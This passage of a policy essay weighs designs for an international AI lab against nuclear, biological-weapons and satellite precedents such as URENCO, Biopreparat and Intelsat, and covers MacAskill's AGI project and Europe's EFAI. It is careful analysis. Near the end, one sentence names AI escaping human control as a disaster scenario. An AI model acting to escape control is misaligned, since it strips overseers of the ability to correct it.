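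In 1993 the company reorganised, concentrating plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A member may withdraw with a year's notice and could continue to run the plant on its territory, but the IAEA experts thought it would struggle to make new centrifuges or restart research on its own. The members had given up some equality in know-how and become more dependent on one another.

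An AI lab could divide its work in the same way, with one country preparing data, another developing training methods and a third testing models. This would be a weaker barrier than URENCO's, because a spy or a departing engineer can carry code on a small drive, while a centrifuge factory takes years to build. Dividing the work might also slow the lab down, as it did at ITER.

EURODIF, another enrichment company, shared much less technology with its members. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran invested in it, but its only plant was in France and only France had the sensitive technology. The other members received enriched uranium in proportion to their investment. They couldn't use EURODIF to learn how to build a plant, so it did more than URENCO to prevent breakout by weaker members.

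The drawback was that EURODIF's other investors depended on France. When EURODIF needed to replace its technology, they had to rely on a confidential French assessment of the risks. The IAEA experts thought that this model would appeal mainly to states that wanted fuel and had little interest in management or advanced technology. An AI lab that offered only remote access would have similar strengths and weaknesses. Such an arrangement would also not stop the host from seizing the lab.

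URENCO's worst failure involved someone from outside its member states. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for FDO, a Dutch contractor, from 1972 to 1975. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes a series of mistakes. A foreigner's access to the project required approval from all three governments, but a security officer failed to inform their joint commission. Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, was allowed to take documents home, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings.

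The Dutch took Khan off the centrifuge project in 1975 after security concerns emerged, and he returned to Pakistan that year. From there he kept asking URENCO's staff and contractors for information. Pakistan also bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges. According to *Part 1*, the seriousness of what he had done became known only in 1979.

In Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, a member asked the prime minister why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the security breaches. She answered that a Dutch report had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities. Whatever the reason for the delay, any shared lab would face the same risk, because the member where a leak happens usually knows about it first and may be too embarrassed or too slow to warn the others.

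The Los Angeles Times article *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that URENCO's technology apparently reached Libya and North Korea, as well as Pakistan and Iran. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, adds Iraq and Brazil, and raises the question of whether there has ever been "a bigger disaster for nonproliferation". The IAEA experts, by contrast, treat URENCO as a good model of multinational management. Both views are defensible, because URENCO's members kept their agreement with one another while their secrets leaked to other countries.

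A parity lab would be particularly vulnerable to leaks because many people would know its secrets. Suppose each person with full know-how has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. With 300 such people, the chance of at least one leak is 26% a year. If the lab trained engineers from every member and 1,000 people had the know-how, the chance would be 63%. Careful vetting could reduce these figures, but *Part 1* points out that security clearances were not designed to stop the spread of nuclear technology. An AI lab would have to check for more than loyalty to a member's government, since a loyal engineer might help that government break out.

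URENCO's governments responded by restricting what the plants' operators could know. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that a separate company now holds the centrifuge technology and that enrichment plants are in principle "black boxes", meaning the firms that run them can't see how the machines inside work. There are a few exceptions, such as regulators who need to check that a plant is safe. All three governments must also approve any new plant in another country.

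An AI lab could put sealed servers in every member's country. Members would have equal access to the model and could have equal inference capacity, but they would not have the weights or the know-how. This design would work well for preventing breakout but poorly for a member that wanted to be able to manage alone if the lab collapsed.

### Secret programmes

A member with a secret programme can keep all the benefits of the lab while it prepares to leave. The Soviet Union did something similar with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and production of biological weapons. It helped write the treaty, signed it, and then expanded its biological weapons programme.

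*Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974, an organisation that hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology and drug research. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the Ministry of Defence's own facilities probably employed another 15,000.

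The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and Western governments missed the clues they had. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a site in Sverdlovsk, but a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat's facilities in January 1991, more than 16 years after its creation.

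Part of the Soviet motive was distrust. Davis writes that the Soviet Union did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own biological weapons. American intelligence may have added to this distrust. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the researchers Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the United States had run a deception campaign in the late 1960s, falsely implying it had a secret programme. They call the campaign a horrendous mistake.

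False suspicion also makes cheating more attractive under the formula above. A member that thinks the others are cheating expects less from the lab, so it has less to lose. If this cut *L* from 30 to 10, deterring a member that could gain 10 by cheating would require a 50% risk of detection instead of 25%. The lab's founders therefore need inspections that can clear honest members as well as catch dishonest ones.

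A large AI programme should be easier to find than Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Thousands of advanced chips use a lot of electricity, give off heat and come from only a few suppliers. But data centres, like drug factories, have ordinary civilian uses. An inspector who finds one still has to work out what it is being used for, and a government could split a secret project among several innocent-looking ones.

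Forethought's draft treaty would let members use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model only with the project's approval and oversight. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take about a ninth as many in two years. Dangerous training runs would soon fall below a fixed limit, so the project would be able to change it. Each time the project lowered the limit, however, it would have more data centres to inspect.

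Inspectors also have to find the programme before it succeeds. Suppose they have a 4% chance of discovering it each month. If the cheat needs two years, they will find it in time with a probability of about 62.5%, which is just enough to deter a member that would gain 50 from success and lose 30 if caught. If better AI cuts the work to six months, the probability falls to about 22%, and cheating is worthwhile even for a member that would gain only 10 and face the same loss. Detection lag therefore matters here, as it does in models of AI races, where it limits how long rivals can hold back together. An inspection system that worked when the lab opened could stop deterring cheating as AI improves, even if the inspectors are just as skilled.

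Shared staff could help, because people who work together notice when colleagues disappear. Pasechnik's defection is also a reason to protect whistleblowers and offer them somewhere safe to go. A programme that needs 50,000 people has many possible informants, but a secret AI programme could be much smaller, especially if AI did most of the research.

Detection deters a member only if that member expects the others to act. If they would punish cheating only half the time, an *L* of 30 averages 15, and the chance of detection needed to deter a gain of 10 rises from 25% to 40%. The IAEA experts wanted responses from a cheat's partners, the agency, the other members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the United Nations Security Council. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto Security Council action, and two of them have most of the world's AI compute.

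Forethought's plan has the same gap. Enforcing its agreements would be a major decision, requiring two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52%, so the other members could never punish it by vote. They would instead have to use the off-switches, refuse to decrypt the weights or stop selling it chip-making machines.

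## Alternatives to parity among members

Founders who doubt that parity would keep the peace, or that the United States would accept it, could give the lab a different aim. They could agree to unequal control, keep the strongest systems inside the lab, share only the benefits of AI, or use AI chips to prevent sudden changes in the balance. Countries other than the United States and China might also care less about equality among themselves than about matching those two powers.

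### Weighted control

"Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought, openly gives the strongest member the most power. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions would require two-thirds, so the United States would need other members with another 14.7% of the votes to agree. These decisions include which company develops the AI, what principles it follows, and when to deploy a model or release its weights.

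How well this protects the smaller founders depends on whether decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes this condition, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight. The draft treaty leaves it out. If China bought 15% of the equity, it and the United States could then decide when to deploy AGI even if all the other founders objected.

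Companies could weaken the protection further, because they may buy equity but get no votes. If they bought all 23% of the equity that the plan offers to later investors, and the project counted only countries' shares, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes. It could then make every major decision alone, unless the project kept the rule that six of the nine founders must agree.

The original Intelsat began with an even larger American majority. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, the United States had 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had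 not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 ended this majority by capping the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system. After a transition that lasted until 1979, they also ended the management role of COMSAT, the private American company that had run the satellites. COMSAT still represented the United States in Intelsat, and GAO recorded its share in 1996 as 19%, which was still the largest of any member.

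The United States had expected to lose influence in Intelsat. It wanted control during the first few years, when Intelsat would choose its type of satellite, and in return it promised to renegotiate later. Everyone involved expected the American lead in technology to shrink by then.

An AGI project might face its most important decisions late, and the American lead might grow. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If AGI made research ten times faster, those five years would bring fifty years of progress at today's pace, while the United States held a majority. The United States would then have much less reason to accept a cap of 40% than it had in 1973.

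Intelsat also gave all its members free access to its inventions and technical information, although their votes were unequal. MacAskill's plan does not guarantee members the same access. The draft treaty lists their benefits as a share of the AGI project's profits, influence over its decisions and the right to buy advanced chips. The project itself would own the models and other intellectual property.

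The founders of an AI lab could copy Intelsat and combine weighted votes with equal know-how. This arrangement can work quickly, since Intelsat covered the whole world within five years of its creation. It gave members contracts in proportion to their investment only when their companies' bids were competitive on price and quality, which avoided the division of work that slowed ITER. But satellites were easier to share than AI would be. Armed forces built their own classified systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. An AI lab would have trouble keeping military technology separate, because the same model can serve both an army and a telephone company.

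Intelsat is also only weak evidence that allies can pressure the United States into sharing. The American government chose an international system before consulting its allies, partly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. The countries that supply chips and chip-making machines are in a stronger position today. Forethought points out that this could also slow negotiations, because countries with more to offer may hold out for better terms.

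### Central use

Members could avoid many arguments over who should have the strongest AI if the lab gave none of them a copy. MAGIC would work roughly like this, since its lab would share only the results it had vetted.

A stricter design would centralise the running of AI as well as its development. An international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced chips in a few secure facilities, and states would apply to use them. The organisation would cap the capabilities of AI outside the facilities and adjust the cap as technology improved. Each state would keep some means of stopping the organisation, from shared off-switches to a military attack in the worst case, much as rivals could stop each other under MAIM.

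The main advantage of running the models centrally, instead of giving members the weights, is that the organisation could see how members used AI. Members with equal capabilities would still have reason to compete by automating their factories and armies with fewer human checks. A central operator could refuse a dangerous request or slow all members down at the same time, which it could not do once members had the weights.

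Members would not need equal shares. Suppose the organisation can run a million copies of a model for A, B and C. It gives each member a basic quota of 200,000 and keeps the other 400,000 for projects it approves. A has the most companies and scientists, so its projects receive 300,000 of these, while B's receive 80,000 and C's receive 20,000. A can then use 500,000 copies and C 220,000. A has a little over twice as many as C, down from seven and a half times as many when each relied on its own chips. The organisation could narrow the gap further by making the basic quotas larger.

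Approving projects would be difficult. A factory that makes tractors this year could make military drones next year, especially if AI and robots do most of the work and can switch tasks without retraining. To judge an application, the organisation would need to know a lot about a member's industrial plans, and some of the officials reading those plans would come from rival countries.

States would also have to give up nearly all their advanced chips. If every country handed over 80% of its chips, the United States would still have about 14% of the world total at home, more than the 10% that China has now. For both to keep an equal 2% of the world total, China could keep a fifth of its chips, but the United States could keep less than 3% of its own. American companies own most of those chips and would want payment for them.

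The European Coal and Steel Community is a partial precedent for central use of AI. France, West Germany and four neighbours set it up in 1951 to make another war between them materially impossible. They gave a joint authority power over two industries that every army depended on, and it could make many decisions without unanimous consent. But the authority regulated mines and steelworks that other people owned, while an organisation that used AI centrally would run the machines itself.

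This arrangement would protect members from one another by making all of them depend on the organisation. If a small group took control of it, no state would have similarly strong AI to resist with. Members could threaten to shut the organisation down, but the threat would become less believable as their hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on it. Governments might tolerate a good deal of abuse before accepting the damage a shutdown would do to their own economies.

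### Restricting AI research and sharing the rest

A lab could instead let members have most kinds of AI and withhold only the most dangerous. In a research note, Forethought proposes that an international project should mainly limit AI systems' ability to do AI research and development, while promoting helpful abilities such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Forethought expects this to win more support from industry and make states less inclined to race, but is unsure whether it is technically feasible.

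MacAskill's draft treaty would let a member train a very large model of its own, with the project's approval, if the member let overseers verify that the model could not automate much of AI research. A German company might get permission for a model that designs machine tools, for example, but not for one that designs better AI models.

This restriction would make unequal capabilities less dangerous because it targets the feedback that can turn a small lead into a large one. Members might more easily accept differences in their medical or industrial AI if they knew those differences would not suddenly widen.

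It is hard to limit a model's use for AI research without limiting its other uses, because AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments. Customers want models that are good at all of these, and a model that can rewrite a bank's software can probably improve the software that trains AI. Developers could leave papers about AI out of the training data, teach the model to refuse research tasks, or block such requests on the lab's servers. A member that had the weights could undo the first two measures with further training, so the restriction would work much better if members could only use the model remotely.

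Even if permitted models helped only modestly with research, the effect could matter over time. If they made research 30% faster in the country with the most chips and 10% faster elsewhere, that country would have done the equivalent of six and a half years of research after five years, and the others five and a half. That one-year lead would be longer than the present gap between American and Chinese models.

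Members and outsiders would still want a share of the income. Forethought would reserve 10% of the equity for countries that keep to the project's rules, but this would be worth much more per person in small countries than in large ones. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, and 200 countries with 8 billion people qualified, each country would get $250 million plus $6.25 for every inhabitant. That is about $31 per person in a country of 10 million people and $6.50 in a country of a billion.

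Intelsat shared some benefits through its prices, because its rules did not let it charge one group of countries more than another. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries, which would otherwise have paid much more, got the same cuts. According to Forethought, this was one reason rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat in its old form. The United States also had less interest in winning over developing countries after the Cold War, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

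Poor countries could lose their share of an AI project's income. A powerful member may pay the others while it needs their cooperation, but once it no longer does, they would have little means of enforcing its promise to pay. Benefit sharing is therefore a weak substitute for parity if a country is worried about domination. It may still be a good bargain for a country with no realistic prospect of building frontier AI.

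### Guarantees built into chips

Members could also keep their own AI programmes, even if unequal in size, and use security features in advanced chips to assure one another that none of them was about to upset the balance of power. Supporters of this approach want manufacturers to add these features. A small secure processor could check each job against a set of rules and block any that broke them. Every chip would have its own identity number, and a shared register would record who owned it. States that refused these controls would be unable to buy the newest chips.

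The rules could limit the size of training runs, require the owner to report them, or forbid certain kinds of training. If several governments had to approve every change with their own cryptographic keys, none could secretly loosen the rules for its own chips. These guarantees would operate every day, unlike off-switches, which deal with a member that has already seized something.

Such rules can leave members very unequal. Suppose member A has 750,000 chips and member B has 150,000, and neither may use more than twice the other's total for one training run. A's largest run could then use 300,000 chips, so B would know that A could not suddenly put all its chips into a single attempt to reach superintelligence. But A could use its other 450,000 chips to run models, and so could still have far more copies at work than B.

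The balance could also change without any member breaking a rule. The secure processor can count the operations used to train a model, but nobody can tell from that number how much the model would help in a war. Members would still have to agree on a limit and revise it as algorithms improved. They would also need separate agreements about drones and other weapons.

Existing chips would be the most immediate problem. If manufacturers added the new features today, and the world's stock of chips doubled every year, an eighth of the stock would still lack them after three years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, a state that had kept 100,000 of the old chips in a warehouse could by then do training that would take 2.7 million of them today. The states would therefore need to register old chips as well, or fit them with new controls.

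China makes some of its own chips, so its manufacturers would have to add the same features. Chinese and American officials would each worry that the other country's chips had hidden back doors. Each country could publish its designs and let the other cut open chips picked at random, though the companies would dislike revealing so much. Such guarantees would take years to design, manufacture and install, so they would be more useful if governments started long before they expected a crisis.

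### Matching the United States and China

Countries that trail both leading powers may not want to choose between them. Some people in these countries propose an "Airbus for AI", after the company in which European states combined their aircraft makers to compete with American ones. Members would pool money and chips. Their AI capabilities could be unequal as long as the group kept up with the leaders.

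In MacAskill's plan, such a project is mainly a bargaining threat, but Forethought suggests that other democracies could actually build up their own AI if AGI took long enough to arrive. They could then threaten to race faster and neglect safety, or to sell model weights to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in an international AGI project. This would give them some influence with much less danger.

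Europe has now started a modest version. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The official statement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as an open, nonprofit research lab for projects that are too long-term for private investors and need too much computing power for universities. It is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years.

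The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, the equivalent of running about 11,400 chips day and night. If those were all Nvidia H100s, they would make up less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. EFAI's compute would come from public facilities. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, notes that the value of that compute will depend on the type of chips and on whether enough of them can work together.

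The budget is also small for frontier AI. The private money averages €160 million a year, and part of it will come as computing time and engineering help. *Frontier AI initiative*, an article by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites an estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. It adds that the cost of developing one grows by a factor of 3.5 every year.

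So EFAI cannot give Europe parity with the United States or China by training the same kind of model. Its founders want to look beyond large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Libnanews lists models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation among EFAI's interests. A breakthrough in one of these fields could matter much more than the budget suggests, but nobody can count on one.

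EFAI does not promise its members equal shares of anything. A consortium of states, which others may join, will own the lab. The lab will hire researchers, choose projects and divide computing time among them. The launch documents don't specify how many hours each country will contribute. If the lab picks the best proposals, countries with strong universities may get much more computing time than the rest. Luxembourg might still prefer that to having no such lab.

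The founders also want open science, though they have not decided on what terms the lab will publish its models. If it released everything, American and Chinese companies could use its results the same day, and on many more chips. Openness could help Europe catch up where it is behind, but it would make a lead very hard to keep. The lab plans to begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

The European Union is also trying to get more chips. It plans to build up to seven very large data centres, with as much as €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors (Avcioglu, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). Construction is due to begin in 2027, and each site should start operating within 18 months of its contract being signed. An EU envoy has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (European Pravda, *У ЄС презентували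 план впровадження ШІ у шість сфер економіки*, 2026).

A share of 15% would be larger than China's today, but it would be hard to reach while everyone else was building too. If Europe had 5% now, and the world total doubled every year for four years, Europe would need 48 times its present capacity to reach 15%. It would also need chips from the countries it wanted to match. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

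European leaders have a reason to try despite this. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). Europe can still download open-weight models that are about three months behind the best public models. But the most capable open-weight models come from China, and their makers could stop releasing them. A European lab would be some insurance against that, even if its models were a year behind.

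### A third developer of frontier AI

If such a group did catch up, the world would have three frontier powers instead of two. In balance-of-power theory, this could be an improvement. For example, if the United States had 45% of the world's AI capacity, China 40% and Europe 15%, Europe could give either side a majority, so each would have reason to treat it well and avoid frightening it. Europe could not do this at today's shares, because the United States has more than twice as much compute as all other countries combined.

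A third developer could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team to a race between two bitter rivals that know each other's capabilities raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 53%.

In that model, the danger a third team adds depends on how close it is to the leader and how hostile they are to each other. If the United States leads China by 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%, and a European lab further behind than China doesn't change it. If the European lab came within 0.1 of the United States and was as hostile as China, the chance would rise to 90%. But Europe would probably mind an American victory less than China would. If the enmity between Europe and the United States were 0.3 instead of 1, the chance would rise only to 67%.

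Agreements to slow down would also be harder to keep with three developers than with two, because each developer would have to watch two rivals instead of one. If each developer had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, a pause would hold 81% of the time with two developers and 73% with three.

However, a third developer might behave differently from the first two. The CFG article concerns an earlier Franco-German plan with a similar name and structure, which probably developed into EFAI. It argues that a public–private nonprofit would be shielded from the commercial pressure and US–China competition that push other labs to "release or perish". The lab could then focus on making AI reliable. If it published methods that made everyone's AI safer, rivals would find it easier to pause together, because faster safety research lowers the level of danger at which a mutual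 pause becomes possible.

It is less clear that politicians would leave the lab alone. Hürriyet Daily News reports that at the summit where they launched EFAI, French president Emmanuel Macron said of Europe's competition with the United States and China that "we want to win this race". A lab far behind the frontier could concentrate on safety without giving up much. If it came close, its governments would have more to gain by telling it to hurry.

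MacAskill's plan instead aims for a monopoly, or at least a large lead, mainly so that the project has time to pause. If another developer were only two months behind, the project could pause for at most two months without losing its lead, unless the other developer paused too.

A clear lead would also mean that nobody outside could resist the project. Forethought acknowledges in another note that if an intelligence explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It proposes that several democracies run the project under temporary rules, and that countries outside it receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. MacAskill expects a coalition to be safer than a single democracy because each member would insist on checks against the others. A country outside the coalition might still feel safer with an independent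 developer that could challenge it.

The choice between these approaches depends partly on which disaster is most likely. If it is AI escaping human control, a single project with a long lead has more time to prevent it. If it is one government or coalition dominating everyone else, a third developer is worth some extra risk of racing. That developer would need to be strong enough to deter domination, but it would not need to match the leader.

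For now, Europe could pursue both EFAI and MacAskill's project. Germany and the Netherlands are among EFAI's founders and would also be founders of MacAskill's project, whose members would need approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. If EFAI used a whole year's chip time to train one model, on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, it would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a seventh of that limit. But MacAskill's project could lower the limit as algorithms improved. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years, and the two countries might then have to ask the United States for permission to train such a model at their own lab.
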